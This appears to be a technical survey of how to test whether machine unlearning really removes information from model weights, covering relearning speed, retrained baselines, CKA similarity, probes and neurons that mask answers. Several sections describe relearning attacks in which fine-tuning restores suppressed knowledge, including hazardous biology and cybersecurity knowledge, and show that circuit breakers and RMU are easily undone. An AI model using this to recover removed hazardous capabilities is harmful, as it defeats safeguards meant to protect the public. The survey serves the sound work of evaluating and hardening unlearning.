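A relearning test may reveal errors that a comparison of outputs misses. In this test, a team fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how many steps it takes to regain the lost ability. If the unlearned model becomes good at LaTeX again after 50 steps, while a model retrained without LaTeX data needs 500, the unlearned model probably kept much of what it had learned.

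An unlearned model's relearning time means very little without a baseline's relearning time to compare it with. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with relearning time. The best baseline is a model retrained without the data, then fine-tuned on the same documents in the same order as the unlearned model. Both models should also get the same range of learning rates, because a rate that works well for one may be far too low for the other.

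The test also needs questions whose answers are not in the fine-tuning data. If a team fine-tunes a model on 100 forgotten facts and then asks about those facts, a high score may only show that fine-tuning taught them to the model. The team learns more by asking about other forgotten facts that cannot be inferred from the first 100. A model without those facts would have to guess, so for isolated facts the accuracy expected from guessing can partly replace a retrained model as the baseline.

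### The anamnesis index

The anamnesis index (from the Greek for "recollection") is a ratio of relearning times. Let $r(\theta)$ be the number of fine-tuning steps that a model with initial weights $\theta$ needs to come within a chosen margin of the original model's performance on the forgotten task. Then

$$\text{AIN}=\frac{r(\theta_{\text{unl}})}{r(\theta_{\text{retr}})}$$

An index near 1 means the unlearned model relearns about as fast as the retrained one. An index far below 1 suggests that information remained. An index far above 1 also means the unlearned model doesn't match the retrained one, because unlearning has made the task harder to learn than it is for a model that never trained on the data.

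For example, suppose that the original model's loss on new LaTeX documents is 1.00. With a margin of 20% the target is 1.20, and with a margin of 5% it is 1.05. These are invented results for a retrained model and three unlearned ones:

| Model | Initial loss | Steps to 1.20 | Steps to 1.05 | Index at 1.20 | Index at 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.60 | 60 | 400 | | |
| Unlearned A | 1.60 | 10 | 40 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
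| Unlearned B | 9.00 | 60 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Unlearned C | 9.00 | 300 | 1,200 | 5.00 | 3.00 |

Model A has the right initial loss but relearns far too fast. Model B starts with a much higher loss and takes 60 steps to undo that damage, so it matches the retrained model at the wider margin. It then needs only 40 more steps to reach the stricter target, compared with 340 for the retrained model. Plotting loss against the number of steps for both models would show this difference, which a single index can hide. The index also depends on random variation between retrained models. If five of them needed between 330 and 470 steps, an index of 0.9 would be within the normal range, but an index of 0.1 would still be far outside it.

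### Equal outputs and unequal relearning

Models with nearly the same outputs can relearn at different speeds, even in a network with two weights. Suppose the network predicts $w\,u\,x$ for an input $x$, where $u$ computes a feature and $w$ determines how much the output depends on it. The input is 1 and the correct answer is 1. The original model has $u=w=1$. An unlearning procedure sets $w$ to 0 and leaves $u$ at 1, while a retrained model has $u=w=0.1$. The unlearned model predicts 0 and the retrained model predicts 0.01, which is almost the same.

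Now fine-tune both models by gradient descent on the loss $\tfrac12(1-wu)^2$ with a step size of 0.1. Each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=0.1\,(1-wu)\,u,\qquad \Delta u=0.1\,(1-wu)\,w$$

The change in $w$ is proportional to $u$. In the unlearned model $u$ is large, so $w$ grows quickly and the prediction reaches 0.9 after 15 steps. In the retrained model both weights are small and each slows the other's growth, so the prediction takes 34 steps to reach 0.9. The anamnesis index is $15/34\approx0.44$.

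*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in language models, under conditions unusually favourable to unlearning. The original model had 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The Korean text was the forget set, so the retrained model, which had the same architecture, was trained only on the English.

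Lee and colleagues then trained the original model to reproduce the retrained model's next-token probabilities on English and Korean text. Georgiev and colleagues used this method, called oracle matching, on image classifiers. For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained a randomly initialised network in the same way. In both cases the divergence from the retrained model's predictions fell to almost zero, so all three models had nearly the same outputs on text in the two languages.

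They fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, and measured the loss on other Korean text every five steps. They repeated this with ten learning rates and compared the best loss each model had reached after a given number of steps. At every learning rate, the matched original model learned Korean much faster than the other two. The matched model that started from random weights learned about as fast as the retrained model.

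The randomly initialised model is a control for the effect of oracle matching itself, which exposes a model to a great deal of Korean text and might have made Korean easier to learn later. Both matched models had that exposure, but only the one that started as the original model relearned quickly, so the advantage came from its initial weights.

In the first experiment, the original model had trained on twice as many tokens as the retrained one, which might have made it a faster learner in general. A second experiment, on arithmetic, avoids this by training both 300-million-parameter models for 1,000 steps. The original trained on English mixed with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, written as equations or as short stories about marbles or cookies. The retrained model trained on more English in place of the multiplication and division. After oracle matching, the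 original model again relearned those two operations much faster than the other two models.

Two networks can therefore have the same outputs but different internals. The matched original model and the retrained model had the same architecture, so if their weights had also been the same, the same fine-tuning would have had the same effect on both. They responded very differently, so their weights must have differed in ways that didn't show in their outputs. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to study features in an unlearned model, because ordinary unlearning methods don't even have the right outputs to train toward.

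Lee and colleagues tested three such methods on the same models. Gradient difference raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 35, with little effect on English. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of only about 12.5. The model still relearned Korean quickly, as did models unlearned with RMU and with a method that pushes predictions on the forget set towards uniform guessing. Training a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model made relearning much slower, and Lee and colleagues developed this into a method of their own.

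The experiment shows that something useful for Korean survived but doesn't identify it, and it may have been mostly vocabulary. A language model stores a vector for each token. In the 100-million-parameter models, each vector has 320 entries, and together the vectors account for about 82 million of the parameters. The original model had learned useful vectors for Korean tokens, and the retrained model had not. If those vectors survived the matching, they could have sped up relearning even if the model had lost everything it had learned about Korean grammar.

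### Recovering what the fine-tuning did not contain

Few studies have a retrained model for comparison, so most rely on questions that the fine-tuning can't have answered. Deeb and Roger gave an early and careful version of this test in 2024. They count a fact as removed only if the weights no longer depend on it. For example, let $Y$ be the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, which could have been 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the weights afterwards have zero mutual information with it:

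$$I(\theta_{\text{unl}};Y)=0$$

That is, the weights would have had the same distribution if the answer had been 1949. This condition is stricter than matching a retrained model, which may have learned the year from other documents.

One of their datasets consists of major twentieth-century events and the years they happened. They divided it at random into five parts of 157 facts each, unlearned all five, fine-tuned the model on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. They unlearned plain sentences but fine-tuned and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that the model had to forget the facts and not just one way of phrasing them. Most of their experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

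They measured recovery by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth part after fine-tuning by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For facts learned in pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% for gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains on wrong answers, at settings that reduced accuracy on other material by at most 5%. The ratio slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80% on questions with four options, a ratio of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 70.4%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores gives a recovery of $45.4/55\approx83\%$. A model with no knowledge of the answers would have a ratio of $25/80\approx31\%$, so most of the information had survived.

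This test shows that a method suppressed facts, but not which documents the model learned them from. GPT-4o wrote the sentences that Deeb and Roger unlearned, so no retrained model corresponds to them. The results also suggest that studies of facts added by fine-tuning overestimate how well unlearning removes what a model learned in pretraining. This is a reason for caution about experiments that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them, although such facts make it easy to produce a retrained model.

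Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, ran a similar test with facts about celebrities, such as which country they come from. They unlearned the facts from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned it on 10% or 30% of the forget set, and tested it on the rest. They also fine-tuned it on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the forget set. The table gives the accuracy on the forgotten facts afterwards. SSIUU, their own method, penalises changes that only suppress the correct answer.

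| Method | After 10% of forget set | After 30% of forget set | After unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 73% | 17% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 55% | 33% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| RMU | 53% | 76% | 14% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 14% | 13% |

Yang and colleagues kept only the questions that the unlearned model got wrong, so its accuracy before fine-tuning was 0% in every case. Each question had three options, so if fine-tuning had merely made the model guess again, the model would have answered about 33% correctly. Only scores well above 33% are evidence that the facts survived, and none of the scores in the last column are that high.

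Low scores are equally hard to interpret. After fine-tuning, the SSIUU model was right about 15% of the time, while guessing would give about 33%. Yang and colleagues take its low scores as evidence that the method removed the facts, but a model with no information about the answers should approach 33% once it guesses afresh. A score of 15% could mean that fine-tuning changed few of the model's answers, whether or not the facts were still in the weights. A model retrained without the facts would have been a useful comparison, but their main experiments don't include one.

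The test sets also seem to have been very small. Many of the percentages are fractions with denominators of about 20, such as 68.42%, which is 13/19. With 19 questions, guessing would usually give between 2 and 10 correct answers, so the result for gradient ascent is hard to explain by chance. The 53% for RMU would be 10 out of 19, which is at the edge of that range, but its 76% after more fine-tuning is much more convincing. Yang and colleagues also report the highest score reached during fine-tuning with any of three learning rates, which makes them more likely to find a recovery. On the other hand, if there were only about 21 questions in total, training on 10% of them would mean training on two, which can hardly have taught the model the answers to the others.

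They repeated the experiment with invented authors and scored how closely the model's answers matched the wording of the correct ones. After fine-tuning on 10% of the forget set, the score rose from 14% to 88% with RMU and from 19% to 49% with gradient ascent. The original model scored 90%. Some of this increase could come from relearning how the answers are phrased, which a retrained model would also pick up.

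It is even harder to tell whether fine-tuning recovered information or taught it again when the test and the fine-tuning use the same association. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, made models forget the names of three celebrities in photographs, then fine-tuned them on photographs from the same collection, with correct answers supplied by the original model. A model that had never learned to recognise these people could also learn their names this way and then recognise them in new photographs. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned on data from a different source, but the original model wrote those answers too, so they may have passed on some of its knowledge.

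Fine-tuning on unrelated data is less open to this objection. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned image classifiers on the retain set alone, and accuracy on the forget set rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. They saw this with many unlearning methods, but not with a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Retained images of cats could teach any model something about deleted images of cats, but because the retrained model didn't recover in the same way, the retained images can't be the whole explanation.

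This is also a concern for procedures such as GRACE, which repeatedly train on retained text to repair the damage from gradient ascent. That training may also restore some of the knowledge the ascent was supposed to remove.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with much larger language models. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents that a filter had flagged as related to hazardous biology. They then applied circuit breaking, a method that redirects a model's internal activations on unwanted text, to some of the unfiltered models. Before any fine-tuning, the filtered and circuit-broken models scored about equally badly on questions about the topic. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. When the fine-tuning text was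 about the topic, the filtered models resisted recovery more than ten times as long as the models with safeguards added after training.

Circuit breaking is not designed to reproduce a retrained model, so other unlearning methods might do better or worse. But the comparison shows how much a test of outputs can miss. Circuit breaking also impaired an ability that the filtered models kept. When the prompt included a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models could use it and the circuit-broken models largely couldn't. Someone who compared only the original and circuit-broken models might conclude that the model had learned to find answers in biology passages from the biology documents, but the filtered models show that it had learned to do so from other text.

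### When the speed of relearning misleads

Relearning can be fast even when the model never trained on the data. For example, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, took a corpus of educational web pages and used a classifier to filter out the 20% with the most medical content. They trained language models with up to about a billion parameters on the rest. They then fine-tuned these models on PubMed, a collection of biomedical articles, and counted how many tokens the models needed to match the PubMed loss of a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

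The largest filtered model caught up with the unfiltered model after fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the unfiltered model had trained on roughly 4 billion tokens of the text the filter removed. The filtered model caught up quickly partly because it had already learned English and a good deal of biology, and the filter had probably missed some medical text. Fine-tuning also taught it the vocabulary and style of research articles, which the unfiltered model had mostly not learned from web pages. Without the filtered model's result, a similar recovery after unlearning would have looked like proof that the information had only been suppressed.

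The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, still did worse than unfiltered ones after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the removed topic. The two studies used different models and topics, and they also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the models could answer factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured the average loss on text, which can fall quickly as a model adapts to a new style. Relearning time therefore depends on what the test measures, so a study of a feature should track that feature during fine-tuning.

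Slow relearning can be just as misleading. *DETER* is mainly meant to make medical knowledge harder to acquire than filtering alone does. Glarou and Jaggi filtered the corpus and, after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed pages. The table gives the number of PubMed tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model, with the ratio to the filtered model in brackets.

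| Model size | Filtered | Filtered, then RMU | Filtered, with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13M | 0.17M (1.34) | 0.39M (3.05) |
| 224M | 0.12M | 0.17M (1.43) | 0.47M (4.07) |
| 521M | 0.12M | 0.16M (1.40) | 1.58M (13.53) |
| 1,030M | 0.10M | 0.15M (1.47) | 2.09M (20.36) |

The filtered model is the retrained model here, so the ratios are anamnesis indices measured in tokens instead of steps. The suppressed model may have more medical information than a model that never trained on those pages, and its index of 20.36 can't mean that it has less. Gradient ascent on a page about a disease changes the weights in a way that depends on what the page says. By Deeb and Roger's definition, weights that depend on the page's content contain information about it, even if the model never outputs it.

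The two-weight network shows how a feature can survive unlearning and still be slow to relearn. Suppose unlearning leaves $u$ at 1 but pushes $w$ down to −0.9, so the model confidently gives the wrong answer. The same fine-tuning then takes 39 steps to bring the prediction to 0.9, compared with 34 for the retrained model. The index is about 1.15, which looks like slightly excessive removal, even though unlearning never changed the weight that computes the feature. Relearning is slow because fine-tuning lowers $u$ while $w$ is still negative, and both weights then have to grow back.

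It is unknown whether anything similar happened in the suppressed models. Glarou and Jaggi do not identify the cause and suggest examining the models' internal representations. They pretrained only one model for each setting, and the suppression settings for the largest model differed slightly from the others. But the ratio rose with each increase in model size, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. Even the largest number of tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens.

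Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models that they had already filtered, so the ratio of 1.47 means that RMU made a retrained model slightly slower to learn medicine. It is not evidence that RMU can make an original model resemble a retrained one. When Lee and colleagues applied RMU to the original model, the model relearned quickly.

Another of their experiments shows that the loss before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of how long relearning will take. Optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi compared models that used separate averages for pretraining and suppression with models that shared them. In one pair of models with 224 million parameters, suppression raised the PubMed loss by 25 with shared averages and by 8 with separate ones. But the model with shared averages needed only 2.47 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the filtered model, while the other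 needed 3.35 times as many. Nearly all the extra loss from sharing averages disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. The model with shared averages therefore resembles model B in the invented example.

### Relearning a general mechanism

These complications matter even more for induction heads than for facts. LaTeX is full of repetition, so fine-tuning on it could build induction heads in a model that had none. This could happen even though the induction score uses random tokens, which keeps the test sequences out of the fine-tuning data. Keeping test items separate works for birthdays because a model can't infer one person's birthday from another's. But a model that learns to copy one repeated sequence can learn to copy them all. The team therefore needs a retrained model to measure how fast the heads would form from nothing.

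That retrained model may already have the heads. In the earlier invented comparison, the original models had an average induction score of 0.456 and the models trained without LaTeX and XML had 0.420. With a margin of 10%, the target is about 0.41, which the average retrained model meets before any fine-tuning, so the relearning time in the denominator is zero and the index is undefined. If the unlearned model started at 0.1 and returned to 0.45 within 20 steps, that would suggest that unlearning suppressed the heads, but it wouldn't show that LaTeX created them. Gradient ascent could equally have suppressed heads that formed from other text.

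A team without a retrained model could at least check whether the induction heads were only suppressed, by fine-tuning on short passages in which no token occurs twice. Copying never helps to predict such text, so the training does not favor building induction heads. If the induction score still rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the heads would almost certainly have survived in some form. The team would learn little if the score stayed at 0.1, because training on text without repetition also favors suppressing any heads that remain.

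## Looking for the feature inside the unlearned model

A relearning test can show that something useful survived unlearning, but not what survived. A team interested in induction heads can skip the fine-tuning and compute the induction score of every head in the unlearned model. To support an origin claim, they must also compare those heads with the ones in a retrained model, and it isn't obvious which parts of two separately trained networks correspond.

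### Finding the same feature in two networks

Unlearning starts from the original model's weights, so each attention head in the unlearned model is an altered version of the head at the same position in the original. Researchers can therefore track a feature between the two models by its position. This method fails if a function moves to a different head. For example, if one head weakens and another starts copying in its place, the first head's copying score falls even though the model copies as well as before.

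The team can't match heads by position in a model retrained from a new seed, because the heads may form in different places. The team can instead match by function, comparing the best induction score in each model. But this requires a test designed in advance, so it can't find features that nobody thought to test for. It can also miss a function that one model concentrates in a single head and another spreads over several, each with a low score.

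A shared dictionary avoids the need for a special test. The team runs the same inputs through both networks and records how strongly each neuron or direction responds. If a neuron in one network gives 0, 2 and 5 on three inputs and a neuron in the other gives 0, 4 and 10, their responses are perfectly correlated, and the team can count them as the same feature even if they are in different places in the two networks. The result depends on the inputs, because two directions may respond alike to ordinary prose but differently to LaTeX. A dictionary built from the strongest directions will also leave out weak ones.

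### Networks whose weights can be read directly

In very small networks, researchers can read the weights to check whether unlearning removed something. Kodama and colleagues trained two-layer networks on logical formulas such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". The network receives a list of true and false values and must decide whether they satisfy any bracketed clause. Each clause is treated as one piece of knowledge. In the trained network, "positive" neurons have large weights on the variables of the clauses they detect, and "negative" neurons suppress false alarms.

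They erased a target clause in three ways, choosing settings at which the network no longer recognised the target but still recognised other clauses. The first was gradient ascent. The second, the task vector method, fine-tunes a copy of the network on the target clause and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. The third, distillation, trains a new network from random initial weights to imitate the original network on data without the target clause.

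They then fine-tuned the erased networks for up to 60 epochs and recorded when each recognised at least 80% of the inputs that satisfied the target. The table gives the median epoch among the runs that reached 80%. The last two columns give the cosine distance between the weights for each clause before and after erasure, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular directions.

| Erasure method | Trained on target clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on other clauses only | Distance, positive neurons | Distance, negative neurons |
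|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never) | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never) | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never | 1.013 | 0.989 |

After gradient ascent, the weights that encoded the target clause pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before. A network can stop detecting a clause with so little change because detection depends on a threshold. For example, a neuron with a weight of 1 on each of four variables and a threshold of 3.5 fires only when all four are true. If the threshold rises to 4.1, the neuron never fires, but its weights still encode the clause. Cosine distance also ignores length, so halving all the weights would also give a distance of 0.

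The distance of about 1 after distillation is harder to interpret, because the measure matches neurons by position. The distilled network started from random weights, so we shouldn't expect its neurons to be in the same order as the original's. A new network trained on every clause would probably also be far from the original on this measure, despite encoding the target perfectly.

Training on the other clauses never restored the target clause after distillation, which is better evidence that distillation removed it. The same training restored the clause in nearly half of the networks erased by gradient ascent and most of those erased by task vectors. Recovery was easier still when the clauses shared variables, failing in 17% of runs after gradient ascent, none after the task vector method and 94% after distillation. Distilled networks also failed to recover within 60 epochs when the training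 data included the target among the other clauses. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the distilled networks' new encoding leaves little room for another clause. A network retrained without the target might behave the same way, but they didn't train one.

To find out how the clause came back, Kodama and colleagues compared two changes in each neuron's weights, one from the erased network to the original and the other from the erased network to the fine-tuned one. They split the second change into parts parallel and perpendicular to the first. After task vector erasure, the parallel part averaged between 91% and 100% of the change. For a random direction, it would average about 42% in four dimensions and about 29% in eight. They conclude that recovery mostly retraces the erasure and isn't random drift. After gradient ascent, the fractions were less consistent, with averages between 71% and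 100%.

Symmetry may explain some of this. All the variables in a clause play the same role, so almost any training that strengthens or weakens a clause will change its weights by similar amounts. Two such changes would lie along nearly the same line even if the first had no effect on the second. The parallel fraction also ignores sign, so a network that moved further away from the original along that line would score just as high.

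### Similarity measures for larger models

Nobody can read the weights of a large model in this way, so researchers compare activations. The most common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two networks on the same inputs, with one row per input and the average row subtracted, and let $K=XX^{\top}$ and $M=YY^{\top}$. Then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}^2}}$$

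The entry $K_{ij}$ measures how similar the first network's activations are on inputs $i$ and $j$, and $M_{ij}$ does the same for the second network. The numerator sums the products of matching entries in the two tables, and CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional. As *POUR* (2025) points out, rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations doesn't change CKA, which makes it suitable for comparing networks trained from different seeds.

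These tables also help explain why models with equal outputs can relearn at different speeds. Updating only the final layer on an input $x_i$, with step size $\eta$, changes the prediction for another input $x_j$ by $-\eta\,\langle\phi(x_j),\phi(x_i)\rangle\,g_i$, where $\phi$ is the internal representation and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction for $x_i$. If two models give the same outputs but one represents $x_i$ and $x_j$ as more alike than the other does, a single step can make their outputs differ. Dolgova and colleagues prove that the total disagreement over all such updates, suitably scaled, equals the squared difference between the two models' tables, computed without subtracting the average.

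However, CKA is a poor detector of any single feature. Suppose one network's activations vary along two directions, with variance 10 along the first and 1 along the second, and another network has only the first direction. The CKA between them is $100/(10\sqrt{101})\approx0.995$. If the second direction were the output of an induction head, losing the head would hardly change CKA.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used CKA and three other measures on two language models, Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The first of the three, PCA similarity, is the cosine between the directions along which a layer's activations vary most before and after unlearning. PCA shift is how far the average activation moves along that direction, and Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. The team used six methods to unlearn scientific paper abstracts,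 program code and mathematics problems, with 100 successive requests in some runs. They then fine-tuned the models to see what returned.

After 100 unlearning requests using gradient ascent at a low learning rate, Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 16.8%, and relearning raised it to 80.8%. At a learning rate ten times higher, accuracy fell to 0% and relearning raised it only to 2.1%. Xu and colleagues call the first kind of forgetting reversible and the second irreversible. Gentle unlearning kept CKA similarity to the original model near 1, but aggressive unlearning lowered it sharply in the deeper layers, and relearning didn't fully restore it. In the reversible cases, relearning on the forget set, the retain set or unrelated text restored the internal measures about equally well, which suggests that the information was still in the model.

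In these runs, irreversible forgetting destroyed the model's performance instead of achieving the removal that an origin claim needs. Accuracy on the retain set also fell to 0% at the high learning rate and recovered only to 1.8%. A retrained model would still do well on the retain set and could learn the forget set again. Xu and colleagues therefore use "irreversible forgetting", without "catastrophic", only for lasting loss limited to the forget set.

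High similarity to the original model is also ambiguous, because a retrained model may be similar to it too. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares activations on the same input before and after unlearning and finds that they barely differ in the first two-thirds of the layers, then diverge sharply. It concludes that unlearning mostly changes how the model produces its output and leaves its encoding of the knowledge largely intact. But *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) includes retrained models and finds that their early layers also closely resemble the original's. Early layers that barely change during unlearning may therefore match what retraining would produce, at least in image models. Identifying which of the later changes are wrong requires comparison with a retrained model.

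### How near the retrained model is

Several studies of image classifiers include that comparison. On ImageNet, *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) finds that some unlearned models have outputs close to the retrained model's but representations closer to the original's. Others, including those unlearned by gradient ascent, resemble neither. Part of the resemblance to the original could come from shared initial weights, so it helps to know how similar retrained models are to one another.

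Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 without one of its ten classes, plus another retrained network as a control. They then measured how similar each unlearned model was to the ten retrained networks, separately on images from the forgotten class and on the rest. Among the unlearning methods, SSD weakens the weights most important to the forget set, Amnesiac trains on wrong labels, and POUR-D is designed to change representations.

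| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | CKA with retrained models, forgotten class | CKA with retrained models, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained control | 0.00% | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| Original | 98.65% | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 0.891 |
| SSD | 0.00% | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00% | 0.087 | 0.786 |

All four unlearned models look successful when judged by accuracy. On images from the forgotten class, POUR-D was the most similar to the retrained models, but it closed less than a quarter of the gap between the original and the control. SCRUB and Amnesiac produced models that were less similar to the retrained models than the original was. On the other classes, the original was about as similar to the retrained models as the retrained models were to one another, and all four unlearned models were less similar. These methods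 therefore changed representations that retraining would have left largely unchanged.

In some cases, the mismatch also coincided with faster relearning. When fine-tuned on five images from the forgotten class, seven of the ten retrained networks reached 90% accuracy on that class, in 44 to 48 epochs. SSD took 25 to 35 epochs, and POUR-D took 15 or 16 in the two of its three runs that succeeded. Amnesiac never reached 90%, although its representations were by far the furthest of the four from those of the retrained networks.

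In one positive result, *AI Engram* (2026) reports that its own method, at its best setting, produced models with high CKA similarity to the retrained model and low similarity to the original on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Successful removal should produce this pattern, but a high CKA can still hide a missing or surviving feature.

Probe results, like CKA scores, need to be compared with those from a retrained model. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), a model unlearned with SCRUB never assigned images to the forgotten class, but in one setting a linear probe on its activations recognised about 75% of that class's images, so the activations still separated the class from the others. A model that never trained on the class may separate it too, using features learned from other images, so the 75% may not all be leftover knowledge. IDI, a measure used in *Erase at the Core* (2026), corrects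 for this by comparing the information about the forgotten labels in a model's features with that in a retrained model's.

Another approach is to average the weights of two models in varying proportions and test the mixtures. If performance stays smooth across all the mixtures, the two models probably rely on similar mechanisms. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) applies this to language models and finds that, among the methods it tests, only NPO produces a model smoothly connected to the retrained one on measures of forgetting. This is some evidence for NPO. The other methods' failures are harder to interpret, because two networks with the same features in different positions can also fail this test.

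### Neurons that hide an answer

Similarity measures show that an unlearned model differs from a retrained one but not how it stops giving an answer. Yang and colleagues studied this in the models that had unlearned facts about celebrities. For each neuron, they multiplied its activation $h_i$ by the gradient of the probability of the correct answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$A_i=h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

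A neuron's contribution is positive if its activity makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes the answer less likely. If unlearning removed the fact, the positive contributions should shrink. With most methods, negative contributions grew more than positive ones shrank. Yang and colleagues call the neurons behind this growth "spurious unlearning neurons" because they suppress the answer while the neurons that encode it remain.

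The growth in negative contributions is good evidence of hiding, but a fall in positive contributions is weaker evidence of removal. The gradient of $P$ equals $P$ times the gradient of $\log P$, so every contribution tends to shrink as the answer becomes less likely, even if the neurons that support it haven't changed.

A second test supports the same conclusion. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities as though they came from the last layer. Yang and colleagues used it to check whether the activations favoured the correct answer over a random wrong one. A model without the fact should favour the correct answer about half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, the rate was only about 20% in some layers between 18 and 27. To score so far below chance, the model must still have had information about which answer was correct.

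With SSIUU, the correct answer won about half the time, and positive contributions fell in many parts of the network instead of only in the last layers. These results are better evidence of removal than SSIUU's low score after relearning, but they aren't conclusive, because the logit lens detects only information in a form that the output layer can use. SSIUU's training also directly penalises growth in negative contributions, so finding few of them doesn't independently confirm that the method works.

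Masking could mislead a study of induction heads in two ways. If a later layer cancelled a head's output, the model would copy badly, but the head's induction score would stay high because it measures only attention. The score would correctly indicate that the head was still there. But Yang and colleagues found the negative contributions mainly in the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends. Changing those weights could lower the induction score while leaving the rest of the copying mechanism intact. Since heads keep their positions after unlearning, researchers could test for this by restoring one head's original query and key weights. If copying returned, the rest of the mechanism had survived.

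### Directions that relearning restores

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a geometric reason why unlearning is easy to reverse. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on a forget set and split them into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variance. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along these components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The many minor components changed less, and relearning reversed a smaller share of their change.

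In a simplified model of training, they derive the fraction of the change that relearning reverses along component $k$ after $T$ steps:

$$\text{recovery}_k\approx1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a constant. When relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one component, it should have reversed only about 2% of the change along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

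Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training mostly changes the minor ones. They tested this with Deeb and Roger's procedure, in which the unlearned model is fine-tuned on some of the forgotten facts and tested on others. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the original model scored 57.6%. A model unlearned with RMU scored 28.7% before fine-tuning and 54.6% after. Adding the new technique to RMU hardly helped, as the model still scored 53.9% after fine-tuning. RMU's effect is largely shallow, as *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* also concluded from the model's activations.

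The best result came from combining the technique with two others, one that pushes the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original directions and one that removes dominant components from the gradient. This model scored 25.9% after unlearning and 31.6% after fine-tuning, where guessing would give about 25%. With only the other two methods, the score was 37.2%, so they accounted for much of the effect. The model kept nearly all of its general knowledge, scoring 64.7% on a broad test compared with 65.1% originally.

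Xiao and colleagues' work is some of the better evidence that unlearning can remove information from a language model, or at least make it much harder to recover. But it doesn't show that the unlearned model resembles one trained without the data. Retraining might change the dominant components, the minor ones or both, and their method wasn't designed to reproduce those changes.

### The same features in all three models

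The most direct test compares individual features in the original, unlearned and retrained models. Dolgova and colleagues did this for a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. They deleted one class from each of the 20 broader groups, which removed 20% of the data. They trained or unlearned 20 models for each condition and used a form of shared dictionary to match features between them.

For each model, they found the strongest principal components of its final representation and recorded how each responded across a common set of images. Within a group of models, such as the retrained ones, they clustered similar response patterns and treated each cluster as a feature with an average strength $w_t$. They then looked for each feature in another group. If $\rho_t$ is the highest correlation between feature $t$ and any component of any model in that group, the penalty for the feature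 and the overall discrepancy are

$$d_t=\sqrt{1-\min\{1,\rho_t/\gamma\}^2},\qquad D=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t w_t^2d_t^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}}$$

A correlation of at least $\gamma$ counts as a full match. With $\gamma=0.8$, for example, a feature whose best match has a correlation of 0.4 receives a penalty of 0.87. Computing $D$ from the retrained models to the unlearned ones measures missing features, which only the retrained models have. Computing it in the other direction measures extraneous features, which only the unlearned models have.

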